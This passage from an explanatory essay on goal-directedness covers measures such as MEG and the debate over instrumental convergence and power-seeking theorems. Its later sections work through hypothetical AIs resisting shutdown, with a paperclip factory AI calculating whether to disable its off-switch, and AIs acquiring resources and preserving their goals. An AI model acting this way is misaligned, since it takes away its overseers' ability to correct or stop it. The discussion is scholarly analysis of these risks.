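| Stacked timber | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Scattered timber | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

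Z is 8, so log₂ Z is 3. If hiring a crew gives a three-quarters chance of a finished house and a one-quarter chance of a half-built one, its expected utility is 1.75 and its expected label length is 1.25 bits. Leaving the timber stacked has an expected utility of 0 and a label length of 3 bits. For both actions, the utility and label length add up to 3, as the fourth step requires.

Wentworth then splits the label's expected length into entropy, which measures how uncertain the actual outcome is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual probabilities and the model's. If the agent can't change the entropy, it can reduce the expected length only by making the actual probabilities more like the model's, so Wentworth describes a maximiser as trying to make the world look like a particular model.

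This description is misleading when the agent can reduce uncertainty, as a commenter noticed. If the building site matched the model exactly, the divergence would be zero but the entropy would be 1.75 bits. A guaranteed house has a divergence of 1 bit and no entropy, so its label is 1 bit long instead of an average of 1.75. A maximiser that could choose freely would therefore guarantee the house instead of matching the model. Wentworth fixes this by adding variables to the description until the total entropy is the same for every action.

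The derivation also needs Z to be finite. If an agent gets one unit of utility for every paperclip and there is no limit to the number of paperclips, Z is infinite and every label is infinitely long. Wentworth handles this by comparing the labels without adding up their lengths. Each extra paperclip still makes the label one bit shorter.

The equivalence links expected utility to steering only if the outcomes are states of the world. A maximiser then makes states with short labels more likely, as far as it can, which resembles Flint's movement toward a target set. But the algebra also holds when the outcomes are histories. The scores that make the twitching robot a perfect maximiser give its own histories shorter labels, and it produces one of those histories every time without moving the world toward any particular state.

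Even when outcomes are states, an agent may not need to steer much. A commenter imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and an agent that dislikes a quarter of the world's possible states and likes the rest equally. Bringing about a state the agent likes narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to only about 99.58. Wentworth considered this a strength of the approach, because such an agent is easy to satisfy.

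The equivalence doesn't imply that a maximiser can recover from disturbances, either. Wentworth says an optimiser should improve matters from many starting points, but he adds this requirement rather than deriving it from expected utility. The mathematics also doesn't require a separate agent. The label might get shorter just because of how a system changes over time, as when a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley.

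Wentworth hopes to prove a more ambitious result that would let us infer a system's internal workings from its steering. According to Thomas Kwa, who offered $5,000 for a proof, the aim is to show that a system that steers faraway parts of the world into a relatively small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a process that searches for plans. The restriction to faraway parts may be important, because a tree turns the air and soil around it into a very unusual arrangement of atoms, apparently without planning anything.

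## The mouse and the cheese: measuring goal-directedness

Flint's definition applies to a whole system, so we can't use it to measure how far one part of the system is pursuing a goal. One way to estimate this, based on Dennett's intentional stance, is to treat that part as an agent with a goal and check how well this predicts what it does. This approach doesn't specify how good the predictions have to be, and AI researchers have since tried to quantify this.

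### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. If the system is a device, we describe it by listing how it responds to each input. If it is an agent, we name a goal and assume that it mostly picks the best action for reaching that goal. They give each explanation a probability of one half to begin with, then update using Bayes' rule:

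P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour if agent) ÷ [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)]

A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it by its goal. Even a neural network that plays Go without looking ahead is simpler to describe by its goal, which takes a few words to state, than as a device, which requires listing an enormous number of weights.

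The test used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was in the square in front of it. The agent explanation could use only the goal of reaching one of the balloons, plus some rate of mistakes. Each explanation's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole path, so lower is better.

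| Path | Device error | Agent error | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the difference in error makes the agent explanation more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. The triangle that switches targets counts as an agent only if the agent explanation allows for a change of goal. Otherwise the agent explanation's error rises to 92.1 and the device explanation is more probable.

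Neither explanation fits the random path well, but the method has no third option, so it gives the path a 92 per cent probability of being a device. Orseau and colleagues also classed a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. But avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals they allowed, so the agent explanation couldn't include it. This numerical method is related to Fernandez's shortest-program test, and its answer depends on which devices and goals we include.

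### From a diagram to a score

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt drop the device explanation and measure how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then goes left or right.

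They begin with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has three variables: the side the cheese is on, the direction the mouse takes, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The cheese's position affects the mouse's direction, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. So far, the diagram doesn't mention goals. The researchers then suppose that the mouse's direction is a decision, and add a utility of +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The calculation has three steps:

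1. For every expected utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
2. Find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse actually does.
3. Subtract the score that a prediction made by pure chance would get.

Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and how well it pursues that goal. Suppose a mouse gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. It could choose correctly 80 per cent of the time on each side, or every time when the cheese is on the left and 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. The first policy is more random, so the model uses that one. If the real mouse favours the left, being more predictable doesn't raise its goal-directedness score, because wanting cheese doesn't explain the bias.

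For a single decision, each of the most random policies gives every move a probability proportional to e^(β × the move's expected utility), where β is called the rationality parameter. When β is zero, every move is equally likely. As β rises, the better move becomes more likely, and when β is infinite, it is certain. A negative β makes the worse move more likely. In problems with several decisions, the researchers work backwards from the last one. One value of β still covers every decision if the agent can observe the current state each time.

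As a formula, the score for a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [ln m(move) − ln(1 ÷ n)]

Here m(move) is the probability the model assigned to the move the mouse made, and n is the number of moves the mouse could have made. The sum covers all decisions, and the average covers the situations and moves that arise when the mouse follows π.

For the mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The two outcomes differ by 2 units of utility, so e^(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The model's average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is about −0.50. For a coin-flip prediction, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

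If the mouse always heads for the cheese, a model with an infinite β gives every move a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. The score is then 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. (That this is the same number as β in the previous calculation is a coincidence.)

| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Expected utility | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −1 | 0.69 |
| 20 per cent | −0.6 | 0.19 |
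| 50 per cent, at random | 0 | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Always | 1 | 0.69 |

We can read these scores as evidence. If the mouse gets the cheese in eight of ten trials, its choices are about 7 times as probable under the 80 per cent model as under coin flipping. If it gets the cheese in all ten, its choices are 1,024 times as probable under the model in which it always succeeds as under coin flipping.

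### What the score depends on

No policy can score below zero, since the model can always set β to zero and do as well as chance. A mouse that always turns left scores zero. We can predict its every move, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict which way the mouse turns.

The highest possible score is the sum of ln n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each, so larger problems allow higher scores. An agent reaches this maximum if its policy is the only best one. Suppose a mouse chooses among four doors. If one door has cheese behind it, always picking that door scores ln 4, about 1.39 nats. If three doors have cheese, always finding cheese scores ln(4/3), about 0.29 nats, because the mouse could easily have done that by accident. Yudkowsky's measure would give the same scores in bits.

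Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the measured goal-directedness. If getting the cheese is worth +2 instead of +1, and missing it −2 instead of −1, the best β is half as large and the model makes the same predictions. The measure should work this way because the unit of utility is arbitrary. If β were always set to 1, the mouse that never misses would score 0.57 nats with the original utilities and 0.67 with the doubled ones.

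A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes tomorrow's weather, every policy has the same expected utility for a goal about the weather. The most random of these policies gives every move equal probability, so it predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance.

The multiplier, β, can be negative. Reversing the utilities only reverses the sign of β, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and that missing the cheese every time is as unlikely as getting it every time. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares an agent's performance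 with what its abilities would allow, does give negative scores in such cases. To predict whether the mouse will get the cheese, we need to know the sign of β as well as the score.

A high score also doesn't show that a goal is the best explanation. A toy mouse with a smell sensor wired to its wheels would also score 0.69 if it always turned toward the cheese. Yudkowsky wanted to rule out better descriptions that don't mention optimisation, but MEG compares the goal only with chance. Orseau and his colleagues included a mechanical alternative, though a very limited one.

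### Looking for an unknown goal

Often nobody knows what a system is optimising. We might suspect that a program that recommends videos is trying to change its users' tastes, without knowing in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose some target variables, such as the users' tastes, and take the highest MEG for any utility function of those variables. For the mouse, there are effectively only three utility functions to try, in which it prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

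For larger problems, the method uses a neural network as the utility function and adjusts it together with β until the predictions stop improving. This search may not find the best utility function, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the score.

They also use the choice of target variables to deal with the twitching robot. If the targets include the robot's own movements, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. They therefore recommend measuring goal-directedness toward other things, such as states of the world. But leaving out the variables that the system's goal depends on can make its score misleadingly low.

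They also prove that if a mouse can affect how full it is tonight only by getting cheese at noon, its score for the cheese, under the best-fitting utility function, must be at least as high as its score for being full. By the same result, an agent directed toward a state of the world next week will look at least as directed toward tomorrow's state, provided that our description of tomorrow includes everything through which the agent can affect next week. This is useful for forecasting because we can find evidence of the goal before the distant outcome occurs.

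Their experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares called CliffWorld. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row, and at each step the wind has a 30 per cent chance of blowing the agent one square upwards. The agent gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

One experiment replaced some of the moves in good policies with random ones. As the share of random moves rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 nats to less than 0.01, and the score for the best utility function found fell from 26.1 to 0.09. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low, since a perfect policy scored 37.8 in the other experiment. One likely reason is that, under the model, an agent makes its worst mistakes least often, while these policies were as likely to step toward the cliff by mistake as away from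 it.

The other experiment kept the policies perfect but made the task easier by adding goal squares.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With more goal squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. The best-fitting goal can therefore be narrower than the one the agent was built to pursue, and someone relying on it would wrongly expect the agent to ignore the other squares if the nearest ones became unreachable. In the top row, the search found a utility function that fits worse than the true reward, so the lower bound it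 gives can fall below the true maximum in practice.

The score also depends on where the agent spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move might take an agent to different parts of the grid and get very different scores. MacDermott and his colleagues suggest that changing the agent's surroundings might distinguish its true goals from other goals that happen to fit its behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

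### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse-and-cheese example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good. They object that we then can't distinguish wandering about from pursuing cheese, and that this makes any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. But MEG gives every policy a score of zero in this case, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This is true only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed toward it at all. The same answer applies to their example of a stone that craves cheese but can't move.

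A better objection is that a mouse methodically searching every corner of an empty maze seems to want something, yet it scores zero for getting cheese. We would have to put cheese in the maze on some trials to find out what the mouse wants, because a score of zero may mean only that there was no cheese to get.

They next replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the result depends on how we model this, since we could treat the two routes as leading to different states with the same utility. But if the utility is the same, MEG is still zero. We can get a higher score by supposing that the mouse prefers one route, but then we are measuring its interest in the route, not the hole. MEG seems to have an advantage here over Flint's definition, which would count the mouse and the black hole together as an optimizing system even though the mouse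 does none of the steering.

Their objection about how finely we describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheddar, any cheese, legal ownership of the cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If every trial uses the same cheddar, all these goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score. We can separate any two of them with a new trial, such as one with cheddar on one side and cream cheese on the other, but there will always be further distinctions that we haven't tested. MEG measures how well a goal fits the trials we ran, but we can't use it to tell which of several equally good descriptions will predict behaviour in other situations.

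Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid. Each can smell the cheese and watch the other, and they may be competing for it. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or just bad at following a scent, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. They point out that the causal diagram now contains a loop, which MEG doesn't allow. Game theorists have ways of handling such loops, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

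We can avoid the loop by drawing each moment separately in the diagram, so that each mouse responds to what the other did a moment earlier. If we also hold one mouse's policy fixed, we can treat that mouse as part of the other's environment and calculate a score as before. But the score applies only while the first mouse keeps that policy. This is a serious limitation for a machine that deals mainly with people and other machines, since they all learn and may change their behaviour.

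Looking inside a system might seem to avoid these difficulties. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* measures a policy's goal-directedness by how much more likely we would be to arrive at it by choosing a reward function at random and finding a good policy for it than by choosing a policy at random. It estimates this with a classifier, a program trained to sort examples into groups. For neural networks, the classifier uses the network's activations, which are its internal responses to inputs.

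Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can work, because networks can pursue the same goal in many different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. The experiment tested only weights, so it doesn't show that activations are uninformative.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and the model we use to observe it, and isn't a property of the system alone. They would rather study goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many agents, though they accept that the existing measures can be useful if people state their assumptions.

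Their conclusion seems right, but it is less damaging than their title suggests. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, likewise argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. The same is true of a car's speed, which we can still measure well enough to enforce speed limits. Once we have chosen the variables, the trials and the possible goals, the mouse's score is objective. Dennett similarly called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon that we can detect only by adopting a particular strategy of prediction.

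*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether the way a system physically changes is consistent with its having certain beliefs and acting optimally on them. This test doesn't compare predictions and gives a yes or no instead of a score, but someone still has to propose the beliefs and the goal.

### When the goal is known and the forecast still fails

MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in situations like those we have observed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what we can predict about behaviour in new situations. They generously assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that we know its utility function, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the situations it has trained on.

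Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to give its patients the best chance of recovery, which also depends on their blood pressure. We then want to use the AI for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40 per cent of patients had during training. The AI might hold either of two sets of beliefs about what fixing blood pressure will do.

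| Patients and beliefs | Recovery with A | Recovery with B |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, if the AI thinks the drug favours B | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, if the AI thinks the drug favours A | 80% | 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything that happened in training, including how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurred with each treatment. They differ only on how the other 60 per cent of patients would have fared at the new blood pressure. So nobody can tell from the AI's record which treatment it will choose, even if they know exactly what its goal is.

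This is a problem for the steering model as well as for predicting individual actions. If the drug favours B but the AI believes it favours A, the AI will choose A, and only 20 per cent of its patients will recover, even though it is still pursuing their recovery. To predict the outcome from the AI's goal, we need to know that its knowledge covers the situation it is in.

Bellot and colleagues calculate how much the record does reveal. The AI's preference for B over A is the difference between the recovery rates it expects, and it must be at least

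(share who had the new blood pressure and recovered with B) + (share who had it and did not recover with A) − 1

In the example, this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which is below zero, so the AI might prefer A. If the new blood pressure had been common in training, and the two shares had been 0.8 and 0.6, the result would have been +0.4 and we could have been sure the AI would choose B. Observing an agent in more environments narrows the range further. But if we know only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, and not how, we can't use the record to rule out either treatment.

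The agent may also have learned a different goal from the one we measure. Suppose the AI has its own standard of health, and at least 90 per cent of patients who recover by our standard also recover by the AI's. The lower limit on its preference for B then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how the two standards are related, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and we can't predict anything about the AI's choices for the new patients.

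An observer who can design new environments and watch the agent in each can better identify its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that such experiments can in principle identify the goal if the agent is a perfect maximiser that observes everything and generalises flawlessly, but that agents built from language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

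## The paperclip maximiser: prediction without human motives

To measure how goal-directed a mouse is, we watch what it does and infer its goal. In the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, we start with the goal and try to predict the behaviour. We suppose that an AI far more capable than any human has a utility function that counts only paperclips. One prediction is that it would turn the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a similar AI that converts the planet into computers to help it prove a mathematical conjecture.

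Neither machine hates anyone. But critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun suspect that these stories seem plausible only because people imagine machines with human instincts. If they are right, the steering model's forecasts depend on motives that machines don't have.

### What the model requires

The steering model requires a machine to rank outcomes, estimate where each action would lead, and use both to select its actions. The ranking must be numerical if any of the machine's choices are gambles. The model does not require feelings, ambition or a drive to survive. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, likewise requires only that the agent's behaviour comes close to maximising some objective, not that the agent is sentient or evil.

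Yudkowsky claimed in *Optimization* that a discussion of AI's dangers needs only the idea of a "powerful optimization process". If an AI takes a series of actions that kills everyone, Yudkowsky points out, they are dead even if someone insists that the AI is mechanical and therefore not really intelligent. An AI that can barely steer can't do much harm or good, whatever it prefers.

Yudkowsky's standard example of optimisation without a mind is natural selection. It keeps the chance mutations that help their carriers reproduce, and over a few billion years this has produced rabbits without anything intending to make them. Sometimes one version of a gene beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. He says we can't interpret natural selection as optimising anything during such a cycle.

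Natural selection has no model of consequences, though, so it can't preserve a mutation that is harmful now for a benefit a thousand generations later. It shows that a process can produce highly improbable results without motives, but we can't infer from it how a machine that plans ahead would behave.

### Why a paperclip maker might guard its off-switch

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach a further goal. Suppose a factory AI makes 1,000 paperclips a day and has enough wire for ten days. Its utility function is the number of paperclips the factory makes from now on. There is a 50 per cent chance that the owner is about to switch the AI off. The AI could give up a day's output to try to disable the switch, and the attempt would have an 80 per cent chance of working. If it fails, the owner notices and switches the AI off immediately.

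In a second version of the story, the owner switches the AI off and replaces it with a new machine that would make 15,000 paperclips from the same wire.

| Action | No replacement | Better replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 | 0.5 × 15,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 12,500 |
| Try to disable the switch | 0.8 × 9,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 7,200 | 0.8 × 9,000 + 0.2 × 15,000 = 10,200 |
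| Switch itself off | 0 | 15,000 |

If nothing will replace it, the AI tries to disable the switch, because being off means fewer paperclips. It would leave the switch alone if the chance of the owner using it were below 28 per cent. If a better replacement is coming, the same AI switches itself off. A machine with a drive to survive would not do that, so we can compare the two cases to tell an instrumental goal from an instinct.

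The result also depends on the final goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own intelligence or hoard resources would delay the delivery.

Omohundro reasoned similarly in *The Basic AI Drives*, using a chess-playing robot as his example. In a passage Clark quotes, Omohundro predicts that without special precautions the robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012, Bostrom listed five instrumental goals that would serve a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He inferred that many intelligent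 agents would probably pursue them.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an early attempt by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares to formalise the point about resources. They divide the universe into regions and add up the agent's utility from each. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, it loses nothing by taking the region's resources, and it will do so whenever it can use them better elsewhere. The agent needs no hostility toward the people who live there, but the argument assumes it is completely indifferent to them, which is a strong assumption about its utility function.

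An ordinary chess program, like Deep Blue, considers only what happens on the board, so it wouldn't try to shut down other programs on the same computer to free up memory. A reader of Shah's essay on coherence arguments objected that chess programs have become superhuman without trying this or otherwise behaving like Omohundro's robot.

Another reader imagined how a chess program that learns might shut down other programs anyway. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close some programs to free up space. If the chess program's search had used up the memory, it could then search further and play better, and training would reinforce that wasteful kind of search. The program would have found this trick without planning, as natural selection does, and without ever representing the other programs.

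### Counting reward functions

Even if one utility function favours disabling a switch, others may not. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how common such functions are. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and receives a numerical reward in each one.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and stay in one of its two corners. It maximises its long-run average reward. We assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states in every possible way.

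| Shutdown | Left corner | Right corner | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

Entering the room is best in four cases out of six. If the room had 99 places to stay instead of two, and all the rewards were different, entering it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

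The general theorems compare two sets of options. Suppose we can relabel the states so that every option in the smaller set matches one in the larger set. Then for each reward function that favours the smaller set, we can swap the rewards of the matching states to get a reward function that favours the larger set. So whatever rewards we start with, at least as many of their rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say optimal policies "tend to" keep options open.

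They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the best policy would collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer change. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The fraction at the front converts the total to the scale of a single reward. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2. An agent in one corner of the room that can stay there or move to the other has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

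In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, though few resemble the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that this tendency comes from symmetries in the environment, not from anthropomorphism.

The theorems rely on the strong assumptions that there are finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it follows the best possible policy for its reward function. They also describe where agents end up more fully than how they get there, and in some environments gaining power is suboptimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

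*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes the assumption that the agent is optimal. The agent only needs to be retargetable, much as in Flint's definition. Any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies, including one that always picks the worst option. In the example above, an agent following that rule would also enter the room in four cases out of six, because shutdown has the lowest reward in only two. The tendency therefore comes from counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and has little to do with rationality.

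Turner later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a network trained with rewards won't generally end up pursuing reward. Rewards change the network during training, but the trained network may pursue something else or nothing in particular. He now considers it misleading to think about AI safety in terms of optimal policies.

### Random goals and likely goals

Gallow also starts from randomly chosen goals but finds less to worry about. He objects to Bostrom's inference that an agent will probably pursue what would be useful for it to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources with much smaller drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something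 about what the superintelligence wants.

He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assigns a random score to every way the world might turn out. If Sia faces a single choice between two actions with different expected results, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. With three actions, she has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one.

He does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results and actions that leave her more choices later. In many decisions, she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Suppose she will soon choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her take the first. There are three possible results: she keeps her desires and takes the first prize, keeps them and takes the second, or changes them and takes the first. Each is equally likely to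 have the highest score, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

None of these is a bias toward survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so Sia would prefer to play under most randomly chosen desires.

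This is more consistent with the power-seeking theorems than it looks. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a dead end and staying on as a way to reach many states, so an agent must stay on to keep its options open. In the roulette game, the safe option is also a dead end. How an agent that prefers to keep its options open behaves therefore depends on the environment.

A critic replied that Gallow's one-off choices leave out the point of instrumental goals, which is to put an agent in a better position later. The objection seems right about the one-off result, but it doesn't affect the roulette example. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* questions even the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

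In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting itself. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two corners, the best of the twelve states is in Dreamland for ten out of every twelve arrangements of the rewards. By this counting, telling agents about Dreamland would apparently make most of them harmless.

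One reply is that a clever agent would see that counting sheep in ten ways is hardly different from being off. If so, the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do, which removes the reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown. Gleave's dummy variables cause a similar problem for measuring optimisation in bits, since in both cases the answer changes with how we divide up the possibilities.

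Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by rearranging their values. Suppose he gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. We can swap the numbers, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up with the swapped values. Similarly, developers choose what to train an AI on, so its goals are not a random draw. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

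Thorstad's other main point is that most agents have several goals. Money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. To predict a catastrophe, we need to know that an AI would pursue power even if that meant sacrificing almost anything else it values. In the first version of the paperclip example, trying to disable the switch is worth 2,200 more paperclips than leaving it alone. If the AI also counted interfering with the switch as a loss equal to 3,000 paperclips, it wouldn't interfere. But if the factory made a hundred times as many paperclips, the advantage would be 220,000, and a loss of 3,000 would no longer stop it. So we need to know how much weight an AI's other goals carry against the largest gains it might face, not only that it has them.

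He thinks language models are unlikely to be so badly misaligned, because they understand moral reasons. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and said that this would cause unnecessary harm. This shows that the model can recognise an objection, but a chat reply is weak evidence about what an AI agent does when something blocks its task.

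*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. It finds the idea more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. This fits the factory example, where the forecast changed with the details of the owner's plans. An AI that could control those plans would have less reason to take them into account.

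### Concepts, instincts and desires

People debating random goals treat a goal as a list of scores. Richard Ngo, who compared utility to health points in a computer game, thinks we can't understand goals well without discussing concepts, instincts and desires, and their roles in a mind as a whole. He suspects that AI safety researchers neglect these partly because they think they can talk about utilities instead.

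Saying that a paperclip maximiser's utility function counts paperclips doesn't specify whether a plastic clip counts, or one too small to hold any paper. If its concept of a paperclip included pictures of paperclips, it might fill its memory with pictures and leave the Earth's iron alone. In a chess program, by contrast, the programmers define what a win is. One of Shah's readers knew of no fundamental progress toward specifying a machine that would maximise the number of diamonds in the physical world.

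Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Ngo that a number can guide decisions even if the idea behind it is vague. This works well for predicting how the factory AI would respond to its off-switch. Whether or not plastic clips count, the AI will make fewer of whatever it counts if it is off and nobody replaces it. It works less well for predicting what the world would look like afterwards, because that depends on exactly what the AI counts. So we may be able to forecast some of an agent's instrumental goals with only a rough idea of its final goal.

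Another commenter wanted to keep utility functions but consider only those that make sense given how minds work. Ngo was not persuaded. He compared this to the main project of symbolic AI, which tried to formalise a mind's concepts and failed badly, though he admitted that the comparison was loose.

### A planner that pursues nothing

Shah gives Google Maps as a simpler example of a capable system without human motives. It can plan, since it finds good routes, but it doesn't try to acquire resources or prevent anyone from closing the app. He thinks a much more capable AI might also find plans that would get people what they want if they carried them out, without pursuing instrumental goals itself.

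Vanessa Kosoy replied that Google Maps is an irrelevant example because it works only within a model of the roads that its makers gave it. Kosoy was talking about generally intelligent agents, which build their own detailed models of the world starting with very little knowledge. Kosoy argued that any sufficiently detailed model will imply that survival and resources are useful for achieving things.

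Kosoy also didn't think it matters much who carries out the plan. People who blindly follow the AI's plan without being able to understand it are effectively an extension of the AI. If they can understand it, they might as well check it and let the AI carry it out.

Google Maps ranks routes, predicts how long each will take and picks the best, so it seems to meet all three requirements. But it can only rank and choose routes. If a driver's phone is about to run out of power, the app may still show the fastest way to the airport, because nothing in its ranking favours stopping to buy a charger first. The steering model requires a machine that scores what happens in the world and considers every kind of action that might affect it.

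Kosoy's argument still leaves a gap, because an AI can know that resources are useful without trying to get any, just as Gallow knows that a billion dollars would be useful but doesn't pursue it. Yet if someone asks a general planner for the plan that produces the most paperclips, the plan may include guarding the off-switch, even if the planner has no preference about whether anyone follows it. The instrumental goal is then in the plan, and it becomes dangerous when somebody carries the plan out.

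### Where human motives can get back in

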